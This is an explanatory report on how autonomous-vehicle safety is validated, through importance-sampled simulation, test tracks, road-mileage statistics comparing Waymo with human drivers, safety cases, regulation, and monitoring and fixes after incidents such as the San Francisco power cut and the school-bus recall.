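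In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make simulated traffic more dangerous for a test car at selected moments. The surrounding cars normally drove like those in recordings of real traffic, but at these moments the network raised the chance that the most threatening car would do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Dangerous moments are so rare that a network trained on all moments learned nothing useful, so the researchers discarded more than 99% of them and trained it on the rest.

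In one experiment, the test car repeatedly drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic and about once in 310 runs in the more dangerous traffic. After the correction, the two crash rates agreed. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million runs in normal traffic but only about 91,000 in the dangerous traffic.

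If every crash had counted equally, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. Some crashes counted for much more than others, so the test needed ten times as many runs, but this was still a reduction by a factor of about 2,100.

The correction is only as accurate as *P*(*x*), which Feng and colleagues took from recorded traffic. They also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest that the method could include weather, but somebody would first have to measure how often each kind of weather occurs and how people drive in it.

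Later work has moved towards commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related methods to a company's self-driving truck software and found rare failures that random simulation had missed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by Liu, Wang and colleagues including Feng, combined importance sampling with a fixed set of basic driving tasks, much like a human driving test.

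They want the basic tasks partly because, in a study they cite, over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to keep testing ordinary driving, but unusual conditions still matter. If they made up 2% of driving and 10% of crashes, the crash rate in them would be more than five times as high as in the rest.

### Test tracks, dummies and artificial rain

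A test track exposes the car's sensors, tyres and brakes to real light and water. ASAM's *Scenario-based Open Road Testing* points out that testers there can control all the conditions and repeat them exactly, which they can't do on a public road. They can also use dummies in situations that would be too dangerous for a person.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars sold in Europe, uses standard pedestrian cases in which an adult dummy walks out from the near side or runs from the far side, or a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles. Euro NCAP also specifies which part of the car's front would hit the dummy if the car didn't brake. By the end of its programme, SIP-adus had recreated 30 existing Euro NCAP cases in DIVP so engineers could practise them in simulation.

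Euro NCAP's protocols for 2026 require variation in conditions such as light, clothing or weather. This should reduce the risk, which Kidd and Spivey raised, that carmakers design narrowly for the standard dummy. But every added condition multiplies the number of runs. Four outfits, three light levels and three repetitions make 36 runs for one pedestrian case, and testing in rain and fog as well as clear weather makes 108. Three repetitions are also too few to catch occasional failures reliably, since a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of avoiding it in all three.

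A Euro NCAP rating covers only part of a driverless car's safety. Liu and colleagues note that such programmes check whether a particular safety feature works in set cases, but a driverless car also has to avoid getting into dangerous situations in the first place. It might brake perfectly for a child behind parked vehicles and still drive too fast past parked vehicles on the next street.

Artificial weather also needs checking. The nozzles in a rain hall can affect what a lidar registers, so testers should measure drop size as well as the amount of water. The hall lacks the spray from a lorry ahead and the dirt that builds up on a sensor during a long drive, unless testers add them.

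Testers can combine a real car with simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ with open-source driving software around two tracks in Michigan while a computer added simulated vehicles around it. The car braked and steered on real asphalt, but collisions with the simulated vehicles endangered nobody. Using importance sampling, they estimated its crash rate to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track with normal traffic. Because the other vehicles were simulated, these tests are much better evidence of the car's decisions and movements than of whether its sensors would detect a real vehicle.

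### Checking simulated failures and passes

A simulated collision may be caused by a fault in the simulator. To check, an engineer can rerun the case with small changes, such as moving the pedestrian 20 centimetres or making the car 1 km/h faster. If the collision disappears with every change, it is more likely to come from a quirk of the software, although it may still be real but rare. The engineer should also check that the scene is possible and that a careful driver could have avoided the collision. Cases that pass these checks are worth staging on a test track.

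A pass in simulation is harder to check than a failure because it gives testers no obvious reason to investigate. If a simulator leaves out glare, a car can pass low-sun tests that it would fail on a real road. The best check is to recreate cases in which a real car failed and see whether the simulated car fails too. The DIVP team recreated scenes from Tokyo road tests in which cameras or lidars had failed to recognise something. They compared recognition in the real and virtual versions and used the differences to improve their models.

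In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of low sun both in the CARLA simulator and with a real camera and a scale-model truck. Their system is a truck that reverses itself up to a loading bay while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. CARLA lets users set the sun's height and direction, but its images did not reproduce the glare well enough to test reliably whether the camera would detect a person. The comparison was not exact, since the sun was 6 degrees above the horizon in CARLA and 9 degrees in the physical setup.

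A team can measure how far to trust its simulator by running a sample of cases both ways. Suppose it runs 100 cases, with these invented results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 76 |

Of the 20 simulated failures, 12 are real, so the simulator is a good way to look for faults. But 4 of the 80 simulated passes (5%) are wrong. If the team simulates 100,000 similar cases and 80,000 pass, about 4,000 of those passes may be failures that the simulator can't show. Even if all 80 passes had been right, the true error rate among passes could plausibly be as high as 3.7%. The sample therefore has to include many passes, although engineers prefer to use track time on failures.

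The score itself can also be wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive's measure of ride comfort. Across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, so a model could score well by getting stuck. When the researchers corrected some errors and measured comfort by distance instead, the correlation fell to 0.06. Watching a few of the highest-scoring runs is a simple way to catch such mistakes.

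### Assigning each test to a setting

Skoglund and colleagues developed a method for deciding where each test should run. Engineers first describe the conditions the test needs, using the same attributes as the operational design domain. They then rate the test's needs from 1 (low) to 3 (high) in four respects: how well the setting must protect people, how complex a scene it must handle, how realistic it must be, and how closely the tested system must match the one that will be deployed. They rate each available setting in the same way, and a program checks whether it meets every need.

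CARLA scores 3 for protecting people and for complexity, and 2 for imitating the world. It normally also scores 2 for representing the tested system, but only 1 when the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and shines from a direction likely to cause glare. The program therefore rejects CARLA for the low-sun test and accepts the scale truck. The same reversing test at noon could still use CARLA.

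The method leaves out cost, because Skoglund and colleagues wanted to judge only whether a setting can provide good evidence about safety. A team can add cost afterwards by choosing the cheapest of the settings that the program accepts. For some of the dangers in driving, this might lead to the following choices:

| Question | Cheapest suitable setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does blur make the detector miss pedestrians? | Altered pictures | The detector doesn't need to act, and thousands of pictures take hours |
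| Does the car stop once it knows a lane is flooded? | Simulation without sensors | The test concerns only the decision |
| How often will other drivers' cutting in cause a crash? | Simulation with importance sampling | The crashes are too rare for a track |
| Does low sun hide a person from the camera? | A real camera, or a simulator checked for glare | Most simulators draw glare poorly |
| Does the car brake for reflective strips? | Test track | Nobody knows the cause, so nobody can be sure of simulating it |
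| Does the car remember an officer hidden by a bus? | Simulation for many durations, then a few runs with actors | The timing is easy to simulate, but the gestures are not |

The program is still a prototype with some simple faults. It compares most numbers by checking that the value a test requires is no higher than the value the setting can provide. It would accept a climate chamber that reaches 40 °C for a test at −20 °C, because −20 is less than 40. Engineers would have to describe both ends of the range to avoid this.

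The ratings also depend on what the engineers know about each setting. Skoglund and colleagues wrote the exception for low sun because they already knew that CARLA handled glare badly. Without that exception, the program could have sent the low-sun test to the simulator, and the truck might have passed.

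## Testing on public roads and deciding whether the evidence is enough

Driving on public roads exposes a car to weather and bystanders in the proportions in which they actually occur, which no simulator or test track can guarantee. But serious crashes are rare, so a car has to drive a very long way without one before its record is strong evidence that it is safe.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

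If a car has a failure rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, testers usually look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a million miles without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about three per million miles. This calculation works for any kind of failure, if failures are independent and the rate stays the same.

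Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which were about 70 times as common, 3.9 million clean miles would be enough.

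The 275 million miles are a minimum, because any death raises the requirement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance. Developers can't drive that far before release either, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other kinds of evidence.

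### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
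|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated cars on public roads, and the data for human drivers come from police records. Differences between the two sources could easily distort the comparison, so Waymo makes several adjustments.

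It uses human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because human crash rates vary greatly from place to place. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Even without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

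Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so comparing its crash rate with one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

The count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, whoever was at fault, but only if the Waymo hit something or was hit. Police records don't list vehicles that nobody touched, so this rule keeps the comparison fair. But it leaves out crashes that a car causes without contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although it was not qualified to drive there, and stopped in the right lane. An SUV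 trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, but nothing touched the Waymo. Driverless cars usually stop as a fallback, so they may well cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

IIHS has checked the comparison independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. At least two of the three had to agree on each case.

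Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, the overall rate was only 35% lower. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and did not adjust for the busier streets where its cars spend most of their time, which probably explains part of the smaller gap in San Francisco. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no US rule requires companies to report it nationally.

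### What critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from several researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan pointed out that Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on fast roads. Waymo's benchmark already leaves out freeways and adjusts for location, though this difference would be a serious flaw in a comparison with the national average. Liu also wanted an unbiased analysis of the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data, and the IIHS study has since provided an outside analysis.

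Weather and time of day are harder to adjust for. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't separate rainy miles from dry ones or night from day. A robotaxi company can also keep its cars parked in a bad storm, while some people will drive anyway. If 1% of human driving happens in storms and storms triple the crash rate, removing those miles lowers the human rate by about 2%, which is too little to explain an 82% difference.

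The safety researcher Philip Koopman noted that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The 82% reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag and the even larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians support this reply.

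Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that Waymo's safety figures include too little information about the remote staff who help its cars. Waymo pointed to an outside audit that found its remote assistance followed good industry practice. Remote help doesn't invalidate the crash count, but it means the count measures the safety of the cars and their helpers together. If Waymo halved the number of helpers per car, the old record would be weaker evidence about the new service.

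Critics also disagree with Waymo about which human drivers its cars should be compared with. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than average and still be worse than the careful and competent driver in ISO 34502. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early record encouraging but recommends a comparison with professional drivers, which is reasonable but difficult to carry out. The report's researchers published such a comparison with New York's taxi and ride-hailing fleet in July 2026 but retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Insurance claims are a partial substitute. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars, which have better safety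 equipment than the average car.

Understanding AI reviewed the causes of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and somebody was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others somebody drove into it from another direction. Most of the mistakes that the reviewers attributed to Waymo concerned where or how long it had stopped. In one exception, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near a school during the morning drop-off, after braking from 17 mph to 6. It was under the speed limit, but a careful driver might have been going slower. The reviewers worked largely from Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which may favor Waymo more than a witness's account would.

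### Whether Waymo has met RAND's condition for deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was only 3.7 million miles short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. More importantly, those miles were not free of deaths, as the calculation requires. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider.

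The Waymo does not seem to have caused either death. But human death rates include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to count both crashes. With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Zipper quotes the researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and concluded that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that this compares different things. The human figure is the miles driven by all vehicles divided by the number of deaths, while in the Waymo figure a whole death is counted against one vehicle, even when seven were in the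 crash. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 in total. Another option is to count how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, which The Argument estimates at once per 56 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in at least two, and its category for serious injuries and deaths contains only three crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 14% of the time, so Waymo's record is promising but not conclusive. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that about 2 billion miles would be enough.

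Crashes after June, when the data end, will also be hard to classify. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same streets. They have probably killed fewer people too, since serious injuries and deaths tend to have similar causes, but this is an inference that the count of deaths has not confirmed.

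### Rare conditions within a large total

A total of 270 million miles contains very few miles in any rare condition. This is what the 3/*n* rule gives for conditions of different frequency, assuming no failures in any of them:

| Share of all miles | Miles in that condition | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 million | 1 in 9 million miles |
| 1% | 2.7 million | 1 in 900,000 miles |
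| 0.1% | 270,000 | 1 in 90,000 miles |
| 0.01% | 27,000 | 1 in 9,000 miles |

The average human driver in Waymo's comparison has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. If heavy rain at night accounts for 0.1% of the total miles, having no injury crashes in those conditions is still compatible with a crash rate about three times that human average. Human drivers also crash more often on rainy nights, but nobody has measured how much more often on these particular streets.

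The total number of crashes would hardly reveal a weakness in heavy rain at night. If those conditions made up 0.1% of 270 million miles, and the cars crashed once per 90,000 miles in them, that would add three crashes to Waymo's 183. But if the same cars moved to a city where heavy rain at night made up 5% of the miles, they would have about 150 such crashes over the same distance.

Even these limits are too optimistic when the miles come in clusters. A fleet of 1,000 cars averaging 15 mph would cover 270,000 miles in 18 hours, so all the evidence about a condition could come from one storm in one city. Another storm might flood different streets or arrive during the school run, so for rare weather the number of separate storms can matter more than the number of miles.

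Driving records include practically no miles in some conditions. Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so its record there provides no evidence about whether its cars can drive in snow.

### Software updates, new cities and unrepresentative miles

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because each release alone has too few for a reliable comparison. It relies on separate tests to approve each new version.

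Resetting the mileage count after every update seems too strict, because most of a car's behaviour probably stays the same. But combining results from all versions could hide a recent decline behind years of good results. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At its average rate, it would have 11 or 12 injury crashes in that distance, compared with about 64 for human drivers. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the increase would probably be noticeable within about a month. But a month without a death would rule out only death rates above one per 5.7 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Monthly injury figures for each release would address much of Koopman's objection, but they can't show that an update has left the risk of death unchanged.

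The evidence may also not carry over to new cities. All 271.3 million miles come from five areas, although Waymo was operating in 11 cities by July 2026. Its advantage in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so a new city could plausibly fall outside that range. When the New York comparison appeared, a Waymo spokesman warned against extrapolating its safety performance from one place to another. That warning applies equally to extrapolations that favour Waymo.

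Poddey and colleagues describe the more general difficulty of showing that test mileage represents future use. A polling company can check the age and sex of its sample against a census. Developers have no equivalent for road conditions, and can't make one without knowing which conditions affect their cars. Waymo can adjust for location because it has measured it, but a company can't adjust for something like reflective clothing until it suspects that it matters.

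If pedestrians cross more boldly as they get used to the cars, a fleet's first-year miles will include too few of the bold crossings it will face in its third year. Driving more miles in the first year would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct this bias.

### Many kinds of rare event

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that a company may not be able to eliminate failures by continuing to drive and fixing each one as it occurs. When there are very many kinds of rare event, each adds almost nothing to the risk, but together they can make up most of it.

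Two hypothetical cars both fail once in a million miles. The first has ten weaknesses, each causing a failure once in 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 weaknesses, each causing a failure once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car has failed about 100 times. The first car's developers have seen each weakness about ten times and can fix nearly all of them. The second car's developers have seen about 100 different weaknesses, and fixing every one would remove only 1% of the risk. They would have to drive billions of miles to halve the risk.

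The two cars look equally safe in the crash statistics. To tell them apart, the developers have to check whether each car repeats the same kinds of failure or keeps failing in new ways, much as the Good-Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of encounter seen only once to estimate how likely the next encounter is to be of a new kind.

The argument depends on each fix solving only one problem, but some fixes solve many. If a car learns to slow down near anything it can't identify, it may become safer around stilts, sledges and thousands of other things that nobody has listed. A heavy tail also doesn't make a car more dangerous than human drivers, who meet rare events too and often handle them badly. It mainly means that a developer shouldn't expect the failure rate to keep falling just because the team keeps fixing the problems it finds.

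It is unclear how heavy the tail is for today's robotaxis. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of automated vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. That figure doesn't establish that rare events matter little, because a scene that is routine for a person can be unusual for the software, as a pedestrian with reflective strips was for the Honda in the IIHS braking tests.

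### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A company can't collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles before deciding whether to release driverless cars. It has to decide with a few million at most, plus what it has learned from analysis, simulation and test tracks. Companies usually combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo uses one to decide whether a version of its system is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

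UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It lists many topics that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a number of miles or a set of tests to pass. The safety case should also include measurements that would show, after release, if part of it was wrong.

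AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, focuses on the learned models inside a system. It has six stages: defining the model's role in the system's safety, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the system. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and a written argument that it is good enough. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to justify their choice of training images as well as report the final score.

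For a car that meets a police officer directing traffic, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the main ways this can go wrong | Guide-word analysis and driving records | A roadblock of a kind that is not on the list |
| The car recognises officers and their signals | Recorded pictures and runs with actors | Missed officers in another city's uniform |
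| The car keeps waiting when a bus hides the officer | Simulation of many delays, then track runs | A case that passes in simulation and fails on the track |
| Real officers behave much as they do in the tests | Supervised driving in the city | Gestures that no actor used |

Each kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a car meets a certain dangerous situation once in a million miles. Meeting it 300 times on the road would take 300 million miles, but a team can stage it 300 times on a track in a few weeks. If the car passes every time, the 3/*n* rule gives a failure rate of at most 1% per encounter, or one such failure in 100 million miles. This holds only if the staged encounters resemble the real ones and the estimate of one in a million is right, and the team needs road data to support both assumptions.

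The pieces of evidence can also share a mistake. If the team assumes in its analysis, simulator and track runs that an officer stands in the middle of the junction, good results from all three add little more than good results from one. A reviewer should therefore ask where each piece of evidence came from, and worry if the same few engineers produced all of it.

Developers can limit the harm from mistakes that earlier testing missed by releasing a system in steps, first with a supervisor in the car and then without one in a small area. About 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that the system's injury crash rate was below the human average of 3.77 per million miles. This is a modest distance for a fleet, but bystanders bear some of the risk without having been asked.

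### What the rules require before release

The United States does not require federal approval before a driverless car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA has begun work on standards for driving competence, but for now it acts mainly after something has gone wrong, through investigations, recalls and mandatory crash reports. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for both testing and commercial service.

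In the European Union, an authority has to approve the type of vehicle first. Regulation 2022/1426 requires the maker to document its analysis of hazards and scenarios, pass tests on tracks and roads, show that it has a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and report on the vehicle's safety in use.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. They require a safety case, tests, monitoring after release, and an audit of how the company manages safety. One version is for countries where an authority approves vehicles, and another is for countries such as the United States where makers certify their own. UN regulations normally take about six months to enter into force, so the first version is likely to apply from early 2027 in countries that adopt it.

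The EU regulation, unlike the January draft of the UN rules, suggests an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the US human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. To demonstrate this rate with driving data alone, a fleet would need to cover about 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A manufacturer that applies for approval with a few hundred vehicles has to persuade the authority with the rest of its safety case.

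## Monitoring the environment and fixing failures after release

Even a good safety case will have some wrong assumptions, and the streets keep changing after release. A company that runs self-driving cars has to keep detecting conditions the cars can't handle, and each car needs a safe fallback when it meets one. When a car fails anyway, the company can restrict where and when its cars drive, change the software, and test the change before lifting the restriction. Waymo repaired two faults in 2025 and 2026, and similar incidents followed both repairs.

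### Monitoring measurable conditions

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit in the ODD. Suppose a shuttle may drive only when visibility is at least 100 metres, and it needs 20 seconds to find a safe place to stop. If fog is cutting visibility by 2 metres a second, the shuttle has to start looking when visibility falls to 140 metres. Engineers usually set a higher limit for restarting, say 180 metres, because with a single limit the shuttle would repeatedly stop and start as visibility hovered around it.

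A car can often measure the effect of a condition more easily than the condition itself. If its lidar normally detects the road signs on its map from 120 metres but today detects them from only 60, the car can slow down without working out whether the cause is fog, spray or a dirty sensor window. But road signs reflect light strongly, so detecting them from the usual distance doesn't prove that the car can detect a person in dark clothes.

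Some information has to come from outside a self-driving car. Road authorities plan many closures days in advance, and a power company knows which districts have lost electricity. A fleet operator can pass this on to every car at once. But the cars still have to recognise cones and signs, because a list of planned closures won't include a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

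For conditions that nobody listed, developers can add a detector that estimates how much an input differs from the training data. An early method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2017, uses the model's own confidence. A model that sorts objects into classes calculates a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*)

If the highest probability is below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. This method can miss unfamiliar objects because the probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes the model knows. A model that knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars might classify somebody on an electric scooter as a pedestrian with 97% confidence, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

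Other detectors measure distance. Inside the model, each picture becomes a list of numbers, *f*. Developers calculate the average list *μ* for the training pictures of each class, and a matrix *C* that describes how those lists vary. For a new picture, the squared distance from a class is

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

The matrix gives less weight to differences that are common within the class. If the picture is far from every class, the detector raises an alarm. This can catch inputs that the confidence method misses, but only if the model's numbers capture what is unusual about them. A model that has learned to ignore what people stand on may place the scooter rider among the pedestrians.

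Either way, somebody has to choose a threshold, and catching more unfamiliar inputs means raising more false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar encounters and also flags 5% of familiar ones. If 0.4% of encounters are unfamiliar, 10,000 encounters produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 38 | 2 |
| Familiar | 498 | 9,462 |

Only 7% of the alarms are real. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would have about 5,000 false alarms a day. If each took a remote employee two minutes to handle, the false alarms would keep seven people busy around the clock. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.4% of familiar encounters. Developers can reduce the workload by having the car slow slightly after a weak alarm and alert an employee only when the alarm is strong or lasts.

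Waymo's recall filings describe missed and false alarms on real roads, though they don't give rates and the alarms may not have come from detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps in Phoenix without recognising them. In autumn 2025, cars that had stopped for school buses drove on because their software wrongly determined that the cars were in the way. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have prevented the bus incidents, because the cars had recognised the buses. To catch such a fault, a company needs a separate check on behaviour, such as an alert whenever a car moves past a bus's extended stop arm, regardless of why the planning software moved it.

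### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction, where other cars had to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals, meaning traffic lights that have lost power, as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm its decision before crossing. The requests arrived faster than the employees could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment,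 and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't calculate how often the fallback failed.

A power cut, like a storm, makes many self-driving cars request help at once. Suppose a fleet normally makes 150 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to answer. Ten employees can answer 300 an hour, which is more than enough when the requests are spread out. But if the cars reach 1,000 unlit traffic lights an hour and request help at one in five, that adds 200 requests an hour, bringing the total to 350. The backlog grows by 50 an hour, so after three hours 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. If the cars requested help at only one unlit light in ten, there would be 250 requests an hour and no lasting backlog. In practice, the delays would probably be worse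 than these figures suggest, because a stopped car can block others, which may then request help too.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible, but in effect it replaces some human checks at individual junctions with a single judgement for a whole district. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions, and treating those as four-way stops would be wrong. Tests of the update should therefore include a dark signal with an officer directing traffic.

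If each car was designed to handle a dark signal, none would have detected that it had left its ODD. The problem was visible only in data from the whole fleet. In the invented example, the operator would receive about 58 requests in ten minutes instead of 25. If the usual requests are independent, their standard deviation is √25 = 5, so 58 is more than six standard deviations above normal. Someone monitoring the number of requests could stop sending out cars before the backlog became serious.

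Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately, and afterwards wanted the company to be "more proactive", according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. A company could prepare for the next power cut by running a drill in which its real remote staff handle requests from a simulated fleet across a whole district.

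### Stopped school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no known problems at school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on while the lights were flashing or the arm was out, because their software inferred that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

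Waymo describes this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus's extended stop arm. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The fix stops the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

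NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo vehicle driving round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

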